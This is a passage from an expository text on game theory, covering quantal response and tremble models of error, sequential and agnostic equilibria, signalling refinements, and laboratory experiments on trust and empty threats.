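Noisy Nash therefore fits better because it has flexibility that logit lacks. It predicts no own-payoff effect, while logit predicts the right direction but the wrong size. Comparing likelihoods rewards closeness to the data, regardless of whether a model gets the direction right. The result does not show that people's errors are unrelated to their cost, but the insignificant stakes effects do count against a logit model with one fixed λ.

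### Precise and imprecise players

McKelvey and colleagues found that QRE fitted significantly better once they allowed precision to differ between people. An extreme case shows why. Suppose everyone knows that half the players in the same game choose at random and the other half always make the best response. Column then plays Left at least 25 percent of the time, because half the Column players choose at random. This makes Up better for Row, so all the precise Row players choose it, and Row plays Up 75 percent of the time. The precise Column players respond with Right, so Column plays Left exactly 25 percent of the time.

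This mixture still matches Column's play in the hypothetical data, but it predicts Up 75 percent of the time instead of 89. Its average log-likelihood is −1.234, which is better than that of either other model. The own-payoff effect is limited because imprecise players pull every average toward one half, and precise players can do no more than choose their best response with certainty.

The same percentages would result if everyone trembled uniformly half the time and everyone expected this. Average choices in this game therefore can't distinguish a mix of careful and careless people from a population in which everyone is careful half the time. Only repeated choices by the same people can do that. In the volunteer's dilemma experiment, volunteering rates varied between people far more than chance would explain. If everyone volunteered with the same probability p in each of n rounds, the variance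 of the number of times a person volunteers would be np(1 − p), but Goeree and colleagues report variances about ten times as large. They could reproduce these variances with a single λ by adding differences in altruism, so lasting differences between people need not be differences in precision.

### Risk aversion as a rival explanation

Risk aversion can also shrink the own-payoff effect, because a payoff nine times as large is then worth less than nine times as much to the player. Goeree and colleagues added risk aversion to logit QRE with a standard utility function, x^(1−r) for an amount of money x, and estimated r along with the amount of noise. Their estimates of r were 0.42 for Ochs's games and 0.43 for the four games of McKelvey and colleagues. At r = 0.43, a payoff of 9 is worth about 3.5 times as much as a payoff of 1, so Up attracts Row much less.

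They then designed a game in which noise and risk aversion predict different behavior. Each player has a safe action and a risky one. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column plays Left (safe) | Column plays Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Row plays Down (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium for players who care only about expected money, Column plays Right 53 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues prove that Column plays Right at least half the time in any quantal response equilibrium. Uniform trembles also give 53 percent unless they are very large. The subjects, in six groups of 10 to 12, played Right only 35 percent of the time and chose Left more often in every group.

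Errors alone cannot explain that, whatever the error rate. The logit model fits well when it includes risk aversion, with the risk-aversion parameter r estimated at 0.44. The same subjects made choices between lotteries, which gave a separate estimate of 0.31, and the equilibrium computed from the lottery estimates is very close to the observed play.

The agreement between the estimates is impressive but slightly suspicious. Ochs had paid his subjects in lottery tickets for a fixed prize, which should make them behave as if they were risk-neutral. Goeree and colleagues conclude that this procedure failed. Perhaps it did, or perhaps r also reflects something else that makes people respond weakly to large payoffs. In either case, a test of error models in games also tests assumptions about what people want, as do tests with lotteries.

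### Reasoning a few steps ahead

The experiments described so far gave people many rounds to learn how others behave. Someone playing a game for the first time has no such experience, so there is little reason to expect their beliefs about other people's errors to be correct. Level-k models replace equilibrium with a limited number of reasoning steps. A level-0 player chooses at random or by a simple rule. A level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In a variant called cognitive hierarchy, each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels.

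The price game shows the effect of experience. According to Goeree and colleagues, the best response to a randomly chosen price is about 90 when α is 0.2, and levels 2 and 3 each lower it by another cent. The average price was 88 in the first round and then fell as price cutting spread, a change for which level-k reasoning has no mechanism. When α is 0.8, levels 1 to 3 charge between 131 and 133, and prices started high and stayed high. Before running the experiment, Capra and colleagues had simulated a simple learning process that predicted the difference between the two price paths.

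Errors can enter a level-k model as trembles or as quantal responses. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017) compared versions of both in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*. In their standard level-k model, a player at level 1 or 2 fails to make the best response with a fixed probability, and then picks any of the other actions with equal probability. In the quantal level-k model, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced in 1994, players at those levels use the logit rule. The comparison also included QRE, a cognitive hierarchy model whose only randomness comes from level 0, and noisy introspection, in which people make quantal responses and each further step of reasoning is noisier than the last.

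Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled ten published data sets with 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it by the probability it assigned to the choices in the remaining tenth, so that fitting noise in the data could not improve a flexible model's score.

In 82 percent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to at least one action that a subject chose, so Wright and Leyton-Brown used the noisy Nash model instead. It predicted worse than every behavioural model in all but two of the data sets, and the random part made up well over half of its prediction. The outcome was very different in the matching pennies contest, where subjects had 50 rounds to learn and the equilibrium was at least roughly right about one of the players.

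Neither quantal errors nor limited reasoning was enough alone. QRE and noisy introspection did better than the two models without quantal errors on five data sets and worse on five others, counting the pooled data as one data set. Quantal level-k, which combines quantal errors with limited reasoning, did best on the pooled data and best or nearly best on most of the other data sets.

A simpler combination, a cognitive hierarchy with logit responses, did better still. It has only two parameters, λ and the average number of steps of reasoning. It assigned the held-out choices a probability about 10^110 times that of random guessing, compared with 10^90 times for the same hierarchy without logit errors. The improvement is reliable but modest. The 10^20 ratio between the two accumulates over nearly 1,400 choices, and the predicted probability of a typical choice was about 3 percent higher.

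This is good evidence that the chance of an error depends on how much it lowers the player's payoff, but the comparison does not isolate that effect. In the standard level-k model, level-2 players believe that level-1 players never make errors, whereas in the quantal version they expect some. The comparison therefore changes both the kind of error and the anticipation of errors, the same two effects that are combined in the price game. Level-1 players are an exception, because they expect others to choose randomly in both versions.

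The fitted parameters are also odd. Level-1 players had a λ of 0.16 with payoffs in cents, so they would choose the better of two actions 83 percent of the time when it was worth 10 cents more. Level-2 players behaved as if level-1 players had a λ of 0.05, which would reduce that figure to 62 percent. Level-2 players may underestimate other people, but Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest another reading, in which they correctly expect to meet some level-0 players and the model can represent this only by lowering the λ they attribute to level 1. The success of the cognitive hierarchy version, which allows for such a mixture directly, supports that reading.

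The quantal level-k model allows for logit errors, but its estimates still put 32 percent of players at level 0, where they choose at random. This looks like a large uniform tremble alongside the logit errors, much as in the single decisions with both kinds of error. In the standard level-k model, the data can't separate level-0 players from other players who make uniform errors, and the plausible share at level 0 ranges from 1 to 42 percent.

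### Larger studies of first-time play

Newer evidence suggests that many of these "random" choices aren't random. D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, extended the collection to 12 data sets with 366 games and 26,553 choices. They replaced the uniform level 0 with a neural network that can learn many simple rules, such as picking the action with the highest possible payoff or the one with the most equal outcome. By design, the network cannot both form beliefs about the other player and respond to them.

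The network alone predicted play less accurately than a two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy model whose level-0 players choose at random. With one level of quantal response added on top, it matched the most accurate model available, an unrestricted neural network with its own layers of strategic reasoning. Adding a second or third level made the predictions worse, and D'Eon and colleagues suspect overfitting.

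People seem to use at least one step of strategic reasoning when they respond to payoffs, and much of what a simpler model treats as uniform error follows a pattern. For example, a player who aims for the fairest outcome has not trembled. The study can't show whether higher stakes reduce errors, because it rescaled the payoffs of every game to the same average and spread before fitting.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, ran their own, much larger experiment. They generated 1,208 games with two actions for each player and collected choices from both sides, giving 2,416 decision problems. Each of 4,673 people played 20 of them, against a new opponent every time and without learning the results. The 93,460 choices cover far more kinds of game than earlier collections, for which researchers had often picked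 games to make a point.

Zhu and colleagues scored models on a scale from 0 percent for random guessing to 100 percent for a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs. Nash equilibrium scored 24 percent. A level-1 model with logit errors and risk aversion scored 82 percent. They then put everyone at level 2 and used another network to set people's own precision and the precision they expected of others separately for each game, which raised the score to 96 percent. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one percentage point. Variation in people's own precision mattered more than variation in what they expected of others.

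How much players lose by an error is therefore not enough to predict how often they make it. The share of people who choose an action rises steeply with its advantage in expected utility in some games, but much less in others. The harder games, where it rises less, tend to require more steps of reasoning to reach the equilibrium or to involve awkward trade-offs between the two actions. The scale and variance of the payoffs and inequality between the players also matter.

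Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about a thousand new participants. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index, and were less sure afterwards that they had chosen well. The correlations were 0.23 and 0.24, so the index captures only some of what makes a game hard.

Uniform trembles can't produce choice shares that rise steadily with the payoff advantage if everyone has the same beliefs. They can if beliefs differ, because an action with a larger average advantage is then the best response for more people. Researchers can't tell what people believed from their choices without also asking them. A quantal response model with a single λ for all games also fits these data poorly, because it implies that a one-cent advantage is equally easy to see in every payoff table, when it was clearly easier to see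 in some than in others.

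## Moves and beliefs off the equilibrium path

In a simultaneous-move game, every player gets to decide. When people move in turn, an error can lead to a decision point that play would otherwise never reach. Earlier players have to judge how the person who moves there would act, and that person may have to judge who made the error. Both judgements depend on which errors people make, so different assumptions about errors can lead to opposite predictions.

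### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson's solution, sequential equilibrium, consists of the players' strategies, σ, and a set of beliefs, μ, which give a probability to every node in every information set. The strategies must be sequentially rational, meaning that the player who moves at each information set does as well as possible from there onwards, given the beliefs and the other players' strategies.

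The beliefs also have to be consistent with the strategies. Bonanno, in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, gives a compact definition. There must be a sequence of strategies σ¹, σ² and so on, each giving every action positive probability, such that

(σᵐ, μᵐ) → (σ, μ)

where μᵐ contains the beliefs that follow from σᵐ by Bayes' rule. A belief at an unreached decision point is therefore the limit of correct beliefs under some vanishing trembles.

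In the entry game with weak and strong entrants, the incumbent's belief depends only on how often weak firms enter by mistake relative to strong ones. That ratio can approach any value as both error rates vanish, so consistency does not restrict the belief. The equilibrium in which the threat to fight keeps everyone out is sequential, because an analyst can choose trembles that support it.

Consistency restricts beliefs more when several people may have made a mistake, because trembles are independent. In one of Milchtaich's examples, four people all intend to choose right, and a fifth learns only that two of them chose left. Under consistency, the fifth person cannot believe that the first two and the last two are equally likely to be the pair who chose left and also rule out every other pair. Trembles that make both of those pairs likely also give some of the other pairs a positive probability.

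Sequential equilibrium is less demanding than trembling-hand perfection, which requires the final strategies to be exact best responses to trembling play. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) restates Kreps and Wilson's result that strategies belong to a sequential equilibrium exactly when they are the limit of a sequence of strategies that give every action positive probability and are nearly optimal at every information set. The shortfall from optimal play must shrink to zero along the sequence. In the contract game, a firm that ignores the contract loses only a tiny amount if the other firm might sign by accident. Both firms ignoring the contract is therefore a sequential equilibrium, although it is not trembling-hand perfect.

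Consistency has had critics from the start, including its inventors. Cao and Dang (2025) report in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* that Kreps came to believe "a lot of bodies are buried" in the definition. They add that the definition gives no explicit guidance on constructing the trembles.

Bonanno makes the idea more intuitive by ranking how plausible each course of play is. In effect, every action that the strategies rule out carries a fixed number of penalty points, and intended actions carry none. After a surprise, people consider only the explanations with the fewest points. An action with one point corresponds to a tremble with a probability on the order of ε, and an action with two points to one on the order of ε². The analyst still decides how many points each error gets.

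A consistent belief need not fit any single theory of what the other players are doing. Kreps and Ramey (1987) proved this in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, correcting an earlier claim by Kreps and Wilson. In their example, players 1 and 3 can each quit, which ends the game, or proceed. One of them moves before player 2 and the other after, but nobody knows the order. In equilibrium both quit. If player 2 nevertheless gets to move, player 2's strategy makes sense only if either of the others could have been the one who proceeded. But if both might proceed, the one still to move might do so too, and player 2 is counting on that player to quit. The difficulty disappears if proceeding was an isolated accident, since a second accident is very unlikely. Consistency therefore makes most sense if trembles are literal accidents.

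### Choosing trembles to support a belief

In *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026) openly use the freedom to choose trembles. They study sales in which one side may know more about an item's quality, as in George Akerlof's account of used cars, where a bad car is a "lemon".

In one of their examples, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The item is worth its quality multiplied by a personal factor between 0.5 and 1, which differs between the buyer and the seller, so both can gain from a sale whenever the buyer's factor is higher. The seller learns only whether quality is above or below a threshold, say 0.1, and then names a price. The buyer knows nothing about the quality and accepts or refuses.

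In one equilibrium, sellers with good news refuse to sell and sellers with bad news ask for less than 0.05. Buyers take any offer as a sign of bad news. Expected quality is then 0.05, so no buyer will pay more than that, while a seller with good news values the item at 0.275 or more. The market achieves only 0.75 percent of the possible gains from trade.

This equilibrium depends on what buyers would infer from prices that nobody charges. To justify their pessimism, Durvasula and Roughgarden assume that sellers occasionally name a price at random, and that this becomes negligibly rare after good news compared with bad news. If the probabilities are ε² after good news and ε after bad news, a buyer who sees an unused price believes that the seller had bad news with probability

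0.1ε / (0.1ε + 0.9ε²) = 1 / (1 + 9ε)

which goes to one as ε vanishes. If trembles were equally common after good and bad news, an unused price would reveal nothing. Expected quality would be 0.5, and every buyer would value the item at 0.25 or more. A seller with bad news could then ask for 0.25 and be sure of a sale, so the equilibrium would fail.

Durvasula and Roughgarden want a guarantee that covers even the worst sequential equilibrium, so they have to allow for every belief that some trembles could support, whether or not sellers actually err in this way. When only the seller has information, and under certain conditions on the distributions, they prove that the gains from trade are at least π²/(4e) times the maximum, where π is the probability of the worst news a seller can get. Their proof relies on prices that a seller with the worst news could profitably ask no matter what the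 buyer inferred from them.

### Acting well under every belief

In Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy has to be optimal under every consistent belief instead of just one, so there is no need to choose between beliefs. To check this, it is enough to consider the simplest explanations for a surprise, those with no unnecessary deviations.

In the entry game, the simplest explanations for unexpected entry are that a weak firm entered or that a strong one did. The incumbent does better by fighting a weak firm and colluding with a strong one, so no plan is optimal under both explanations, and the equilibrium in which everyone stays out is not agnostic. The equilibrium in which both types enter and the incumbent colludes is agnostic, because the incumbent gets to move and Bayes' rule determines its belief.

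Some games have no agnostic equilibrium, even when the outcome is obvious. Suppose player 1 has an option that is better than all the others whatever player 2 would do, but player 2's best reply would depend on which of the other options player 1 had chosen. Player 1 will take the best option, yet no plan for player 2 is optimal under every belief. Milchtaich solves this with a version of the concept that can leave player 2's plan open and still specify what player 1 does.

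This version can give sharp predictions. Suppose a dollar is in a blue or a yellow box with equal probability. Player 1 knows which and offers to sell the information to player 2, who can open only one box. The information is worth 50 cents, because player 2 would find the dollar half the time by guessing. Yet ordinary equilibrium concepts allow a price of 10 cents if player 2 would take any other price as a sign that the dollar is in the blue box, and so refuse it. The same argument supports any price up to 50 cents. Milchtaich lets player 2 rule out an action only if some other action is at least as good under every consistent belief, and shows that 50 cents is then the only possible payoff for player 1. Player 2 can no longer rule out paying 20 cents on the grounds that refusing and opening the blue box is better, because it is worse if the dollar is in the yellow box.

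The beliefs in this approach depend on the structure of the game tree but not on the payoffs, so an explanation with a ruinous mistake gets as much weight as one with a trivial mistake.

### A quantal response at every decision point

Agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) makes the ruinous mistake less likely. At information set I, the logit version gives action a the probability

P(a | I) = exp(λu(a | I)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b | I))

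where u(a | I) is the expected payoff of a once play has reached I. This payoff takes account of everyone's later errors, including the player's own. Like Selten's trembles at separate moves, the model treats a player's later decisions as the work of separate agents.

When players see all earlier moves, the analyst can work backwards from the last decision, as Goeree and colleagues explain. The payoffs there are known, so the logit rule gives the probabilities of the last player's actions. These determine the expected payoffs at the previous decision, and so on back to the start. When players lack information, a single backward pass is not enough, because early choice probabilities determine later beliefs, which affect later choices, which in turn affect the payoffs from the early ones. The analyst has to find probabilities that satisfy all these relationships at once.

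Because every action has positive probability, each information set has some chance of being reached, and Bayes' rule gives a belief there. Goeree and colleagues consider this a major advantage because nobody has to assign beliefs arbitrarily. The beliefs still depend on λ and the choice of error rule, but the same assumptions also predict error rates that researchers can observe.

AQRE's predictions depend on the payoffs a player expects once play has reached the decision. In the variant of the entry game where a price war ruins the entrant, about 46 percent of entrants enter when λ is about 0.044 and the incumbent responds after seeing the entry. If the incumbent had to choose a plan beforehand, planning to fight would lower its expected payoff by 50 multiplied by the probability of entry, which is almost nothing if entry is rare. The incumbent would plan to fight nearly half the time,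 and entrants would enter less than once in 2,000 games. The payoff table is the same in both cases, so any concept that uses only the table must give the same prediction for both. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* presents such differences as a systematic prediction of AQRE.

As λ goes to infinity, logit AQREs can approach only sequential equilibria. If one of two actions is worse by g, a logit player loses g/(1 + exp(λg)) on average, which is never more than about 0.28/λ. A similar bound holds with more actions. Choices therefore become nearly optimal at every information set as λ grows, while every action keeps a positive probability. These are the conditions in Kreps and Wilson's result.

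In almost all games, the path that starts from random choice at λ = 0 leads to a single sequential equilibrium. In *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, Turocy (2010) turned this into a practical algorithm that works with the logarithms of the probabilities. Cao and Dang caution that the algorithm may have difficulty reaching the desired accuracy.

### A threat that costs little to carry out

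Suppose player 1 can take a safe outcome that gives 80 to player 1 and 50 to player 2, or trust player 2 with the next move. Player 2 can then cooperate, which gives 90 to player 1 and 70 to player 2, or punish player 1, who then gets 20. Player 2 gets 10 from punishing in one version of the game and 68 in the other.

Punishing is a mistake in both versions, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium player 1 trusts player 2, who cooperates. If player 2 punishes with probability f, player 1's expected payoff from trusting is 90(1 − f) + 20f = 90 − 70f. This is more than the 80 from not trusting as long as f is below one seventh.

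A uniform tremble makes the same prediction for both versions. If player 2 chooses at random with probability ε, then player 2 punishes with probability f = ε/2, whether punishing means giving up 60 or 2. Player 1 should trust player 2 in both versions if ε is below 2/7, and in neither if it is above. The noisy Nash model also makes the same prediction for both versions.

Under the logit rule, the cost of punishing matters a great deal. With λ = 0.05, the probabilities of punishment are

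1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × 60)) ≈ 0.05

1 / (1 + exp(0.05 × 2)) ≈ 0.48

Player 1's expected payoff from trusting is then 86.7 when player 2 gives up 60 by punishing, but only 56.7 when player 2 gives up 2. Applying the logit rule to player 1's choice gives trust rates of about 58 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second. Any regular quantal response function gives a difference in the same direction, because player 2 punishes more often when punishing pays 68 instead of 10, which makes player 1 less willing to trust.

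| λ | Trust when punishing costs player 2 60 | Trust when punishing costs player 2 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 24% |
| 0.4 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 84% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

When punishing lowers player 2's payoff by only 2, increasing the precision λ at first moves player 1 further from the equilibrium. Player 1 soon avoids a large expected loss, while player 2 still often overlooks a small one. Trusting becomes the better choice for player 1 only when λ exceeds about 0.9, compared with about 0.03 when punishing lowers player 2's payoff by 60. The two versions have the same limit, so a theory of vanishing errors does not distinguish them.

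Some people may also punish on purpose, as in the private-payoff interpretation of quantal response. Player 2 might resent getting 70 when player 1 gets 90, and might be willing to give up 2, but not 60, to prevent that outcome.

### What an unexpected message reveals

In a signalling game, a sender with private information sends a message, which can be a costly action, and a receiver responds to it. Suppose able and weak workers are equally common, and hardly anyone sits an optional test. An able worker would lose 1 by sitting it, and a weak worker would lose 3. If an able worker sits the test anyway with probability a and a weak worker does so with probability b, an employer who sees someone sit it should believe that the person is able with probability a/(a + b).

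Under the logit rule with λ = 1, a is 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 and b is 1/(1 + e³) ≈ 0.05, so the belief is about 0.85. Other assumptions about errors give other beliefs:

| Errors | Probability that someone who sits the test is able |
|---|---|
| Uniform trembles | 50% |
| Trembles of the analyst's choice | Anything from 0 to 100% |
| Vanishing errors under control costs | 75% |
| Logit, λ = 1 | 85% |
| Logit, λ = 2 | 98% |
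| Logit, as λ goes to infinity | 100% |

The figure for control costs uses the version in which the probability of an error is approximately δ divided by the loss it causes. Able workers then make the mistake three times as often as weak ones, however small δ is. Under logit, the ratio between the two error rates grows without limit as both become rarer, even if the losses are 1 and 1.01. Two rules can therefore both make errors with smaller losses more common but imply different strengths of evidence, especially when errors are so rare that there is little data to choose between the rules.

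The losses of 1 and 3 also depend on how the employer replies. Suppose the effort of sitting the test lowers an able worker's payoff by 3 and a weak worker's by 5. Only workers who sit the test can be promoted, and promotion is worth 4 to either type. If the employer promotes half of those who sit the test, an able worker loses 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on average and a weak worker loses 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. But an employer who is 85 percent sure that a candidate is able may want to promote more than half of them, which would reduce both losses.

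Suppose the employer gains 1 by promoting an able worker and loses 1 by promoting a weak one. In the equilibrium with λ = 1, the employer promotes 66 percent of candidates. An able worker now loses only 0.37 by sitting the test and a weak worker loses 2.37, so 41 percent of able workers and 9 percent of weak workers sit it. The employer therefore believes that a worker who sits the test is able with probability 83 percent. As λ rises further, promotion becomes almost certain, and sitting the test is no longer a mistake for able workers because they gain almost 1 by it.

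Uniform trembles allow a different outcome. They leave the employer's belief at one half, so promoting a candidate has an expected payoff of zero. The employer may then refuse to promote anyone, which leaves candidates no reason to sit the test.

### The intuitive criterion

The intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987, restricts beliefs without using a model of errors. Wolitzky (2024) explains it in *Lecture 3*. When a receiver gets a message that is unexpected in a given equilibrium, the criterion rules out any type of sender that would do worse by sending it than in the equilibrium, even after the most favourable reply the receiver could sensibly give. The receiver must then believe that the message came from one of the remaining types. The equilibrium fails if some type would gain by sending the message whichever of these beliefs the receiver held.

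When promotion is worth 4, a weak worker loses 1 by sitting the test even if promoted. The employer must therefore believe that anyone who sits it is able, and so promotes them. Able workers would then want to sit the test, which rules out the equilibrium in which nobody does. Logit leads to the same conclusion here, but small changes to the payoffs can lead the two approaches to different conclusions. In the next table, each pair of numbers gives the worker's gain or loss from sitting the test, first without promotion and then with it.

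| | Able worker | Weak worker | "Nobody sits the test" under the intuitive criterion | Under logit, as λ goes to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion is worth 4 | −3, +1 | −5, −1 | Fails | Fails |
| Promotion is worth 6 | −3, +3 | −5, +1 | Survives | Fails |
| Able workers are busy, weak workers unambitious | −5, +1 | −1, −0.5 | Fails | Survives |

If promotion is worth 6, both types could gain from the test, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither. The employer can therefore still believe that candidates are weak and refuse to promote them. A weak worker always loses 2 more than an able one by sitting the test, so under logit the weak worker is less likely to sit it. If almost nobody sat it, the employer would become convinced that any candidate was able.

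A stricter condition from Banks and Sobel (1987), which Wolitzky calls D1, agrees with logit in this case. An able worker would gain from sitting the test if the chance of promotion were above one half, but a weak worker would need a chance of at least five sixths. Any chance high enough for a weak worker to sit the test would therefore give an able worker a stronger reason to sit it, so under D1 the employer must conclude that the candidate is able.

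In the last row, the test takes up a lot of an able worker's time, and weak workers hardly care about promotion. A weak worker could never gain from the test, so the intuitive criterion requires the employer to believe that a candidate is able. But as long as the employer seldom promotes anyone, able workers lose much more by sitting the test than weak ones do, so most people who sit it by mistake are weak. With λ = 1, the employer believes there is only a 13 percent chance that a candidate is able. The path from random choice leads to the equilibrium in which nobody sits the test, although that equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* also reports conflicts between quantal response and the intuitive criterion in laboratory games.

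The intuitive criterion and logit disagree because they explain unexpected messages differently. The intuitive criterion assumes that such a message is deliberate, as if the sender were saying something like "believe that I am able, because otherwise I would have no reason to do this". Under logit, the message is an error or the result of a private reason unrelated to what the sender hopes to prove.

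Wolitzky notes an objection to the imagined speech, known as the Stiglitz critique: if senders can make speeches, the game should include them. Later work avoids this problem by deriving beliefs from a learning process in which senders try out unfamiliar messages. These messages are experiments rather than accidents or arguments, and how often each type sends them depends on what it could gain as well as what it could lose.

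## Experiments on threats and signals

Several experiments have varied how much a player loses by carrying out an empty threat, while leaving the equilibrium unchanged. They test whether people carry out threats more often when the loss is smaller, and whether others expect them to. Other experiments have studied how people interpret unexpected messages.

### Relying on another person's self-interest

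*Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (Beard and Beil, 1994) reports one of the first such experiments. Player 1 could take a safe $9.75, which left player 2 with $3, or let player 2 decide. Player 2 could then choose $10 for player 1 and $5 for themselves, or $3 for player 1 and $4.75 for themselves. The second choice costs player 2 only 25 cents but lowers player 1's payoff by $7. Letting player 2 decide is worthwhile only if player 2 makes that mistake less than 3.6 percent of the time.

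Two other versions each changed one payoff. One lowered player 1's safe payoff to $7, which raised the tolerable error rate to 43 percent. The other lowered player 2's payoff from the mistake to $3, so the mistake cost $2 instead of 25 cents. The last column gives the logit prediction with λ = 2 per dollar.

| Version | Player 1 relied on player 2 | Logit, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 35 (34%) | 1% |
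| Safe payoff of $7 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 67% |
| Mistake costs player 2 $2 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 56% |

Players in the second role nearly always chose what was best for them, but two of the 12 in the original version did not. An error rate of one in six is more than enough to make the safe $9.75 the better choice.

The effect of the lower safe payoff does not distinguish between the error models. If player 1 expects player 2 to choose at random 10 percent of the time, the best response is to take a safe $9.75 but decline a safe $7. The third version is more informative because it changes only player 2's cost. Uniform trembles predict no effect on player 1, but reliance rose from 34 to 53 percent. Quantal response predicts a rise, although with so few pairs a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in eight.

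### Cheap and expensive threats

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, found a much clearer effect. Their 50 subjects, in 25 pairs, played each game once. Their trust game uses the same payoffs as the earlier example of a cheap threat, in cents. Player 1 can take a safe 80 cents or trust player 2 not to punish. Punishing costs player 2 60 cents in one version of the game and 2 cents in the other.

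The threat game has the same structure, but the risky move hurts player 2. The safe outcome gives 70 to player 1 and 60 to player 2. If player 1 takes the risk and player 2 gives in, they get 90 and 50. If player 2 punishes, player 1 gets 60 and player 2 gets either 10 or 48.

A third version of the trust game multiplied every payoff by five, except that punishing still cost player 2 only 2 cents. The table compares the results with logit predictions for λ = 0.1, with payoffs measured in cents.

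| Game | Cost of punishing | Player 1 took the risk | Logit | Player 2 then punished | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 60 | 84% | 73% | 0 of 21 | 0.2% |
| Trust | 2 | 48% | 10% | 3 of 12 | 45% |
| Trust, stakes × 5 | 2 | 20% | 0% | 1 in 5 | 45% |
| Threat | 40 | 88% | 88% | 0 of 22 | 2% |
| Threat | 2 | 68% | 66% | 8 of 17 | 45% |

Neither the noisy Nash model nor uniform trembles can explain why play differs between versions of the same game. In the threat game, player 1 does better to take the risk if the chance of punishment is below two thirds, and a player 2 who chose at random would punish only half the time. Uniform trembles therefore never make it sensible for player 1 to play safe, but 32 percent of player 1s did so when punishing cost player 2 little.

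The trust game with higher stakes tests another part of the quantal response account. Punishing still costs 2 cents, so player 2 should punish by mistake as often as before, but a mistaken decision to trust now costs player 1 five times as much. Logit therefore predicts that player 1 will trust less often, and trust fell from 48 to 20 percent.

A single λ of 0.1 fits the threat game almost perfectly but fits the trust game badly. It predicts that hardly anyone trusts when punishing costs player 2 little, but nearly half did. A quarter of the second players punished, so trusting was worth 72.5 on average, less than the 80 from playing safe. But the first players played each game only once and could not know how often player 2 would punish, so some of them probably expected player 2 to make no mistakes. Logit also underpredicts trust in Beard and Beil's original version, where it predicts that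 1 percent would rely on player 2 and 34 percent did.

### Errors or resentment

Deliberate punishment by people who dislike inequality could produce the same pattern as payoff-sensitive errors. In the cheap version of the threat game, player 2 gets 40 cents less than player 1 by giving in and only 12 cents less by punishing. Someone who hates to be behind might pay 2 cents to narrow the gap. In the expensive version, punishing costs 40 cents and leaves player 2 further behind than giving in does, so the same person would give in. Player 1 would therefore be right to fear punishment in the cheap version.

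There is weak evidence that resentment makes player 2 more likely to punish. Punishing costs 2 cents in the cheap version of both games, so a model in which only the cost matters predicts equal rates of punishment. Player 2 punished in 8 of 17 cases in the threat game, where player 1's risky move takes 10 cents from player 2, and in 3 of 12 in the trust game, where it gives player 2 a chance to earn 20 cents more. Goeree and Holt suggest that negative emotions could explain the difference. It could also be luck, since a gap at least this large in that direction would occur about one time in five if the true rates were equal.

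To separate the explanations, Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn (2011), in *What drives failure to maximize payoffs in the lab*, removed the inequality in payoffs from Beard and Beil's game. Some second players still failed to choose the better payoff, and first players still feared this failure, even after repeated play. Later sessions in France and Poland produced the same result. Unequal payoffs therefore cannot be the whole explanation, at least in that game.

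A more direct test would reverse the payoffs, so that punishing earned player 2 an extra 2 cents and cooperating became the mistake. At λ = 0.1, logit predicts that 45 percent of people would cooperate anyway. Resentment would not explain their cooperation but generosity could, so the experiment would need another condition to rule out kindness, perhaps with a computer as player 1.

### The same game as a table and as a tree

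If player 2 must choose a plan before learning player 1's move, the payoffs and strategies are the same as in the sequential game. Some theorists hold that a good solution should then give the same answer for both games, a requirement known as invariance. Proper equilibrium satisfies it in the sense that it depends only on the payoff table.

AQRE violates invariance for the reason that the entry game with a ruinous price war illustrated: planning a punishment costs little if play is unlikely to reach it. In the trust game where punishing costs 60 cents, let t be the probability that player 1 takes the risk and f the probability of punishment. The logit equilibrium of the one-stage version satisfies

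f = 1 / (1 + exp(60λt))

t = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10 − 70f)))

At λ = 0.05, the solution is f = 0.21 and t = 0.44, compared with f = 0.05 and t = 0.58 in the sequential version. The two effects reinforce each other, because player 1's fear of punishment makes the risky move rarer, which further reduces the expected loss from planning to punish.

Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson (1994), in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects*, gave subjects two-person games in one-stage and multistage forms. Subjects were much more likely to use incredible threats, and to fear them, in the one-stage form. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* shows that AQRE's predictions match some of these findings.

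Uniform trembles do not easily explain this result, because if player 2 trembles at the same rate in both forms, player 1 faces the same risk in both. Anger does not explain it any better. Player 2 should be angrier after seeing player 1 make the move than when planning for it in advance, which would make punishment more common in the sequential form.

But people may also reason differently about a table. A tree shows player 2 deciding last, so player 1 can easily ask what player 2 will want to do at that point. Someone reading a table has to work out that the threat is empty. Schotter and colleagues were surprised to find that presentation mattered most in the simplest games, where the empty threat should be easiest to recognize. This is some evidence against the idea that subjects were just confused. A more direct way to distinguish AQRE from differences in reasoning would be to keep the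 presentation the same and vary how likely play is to reach the threatened move.

### Which messages senders choose

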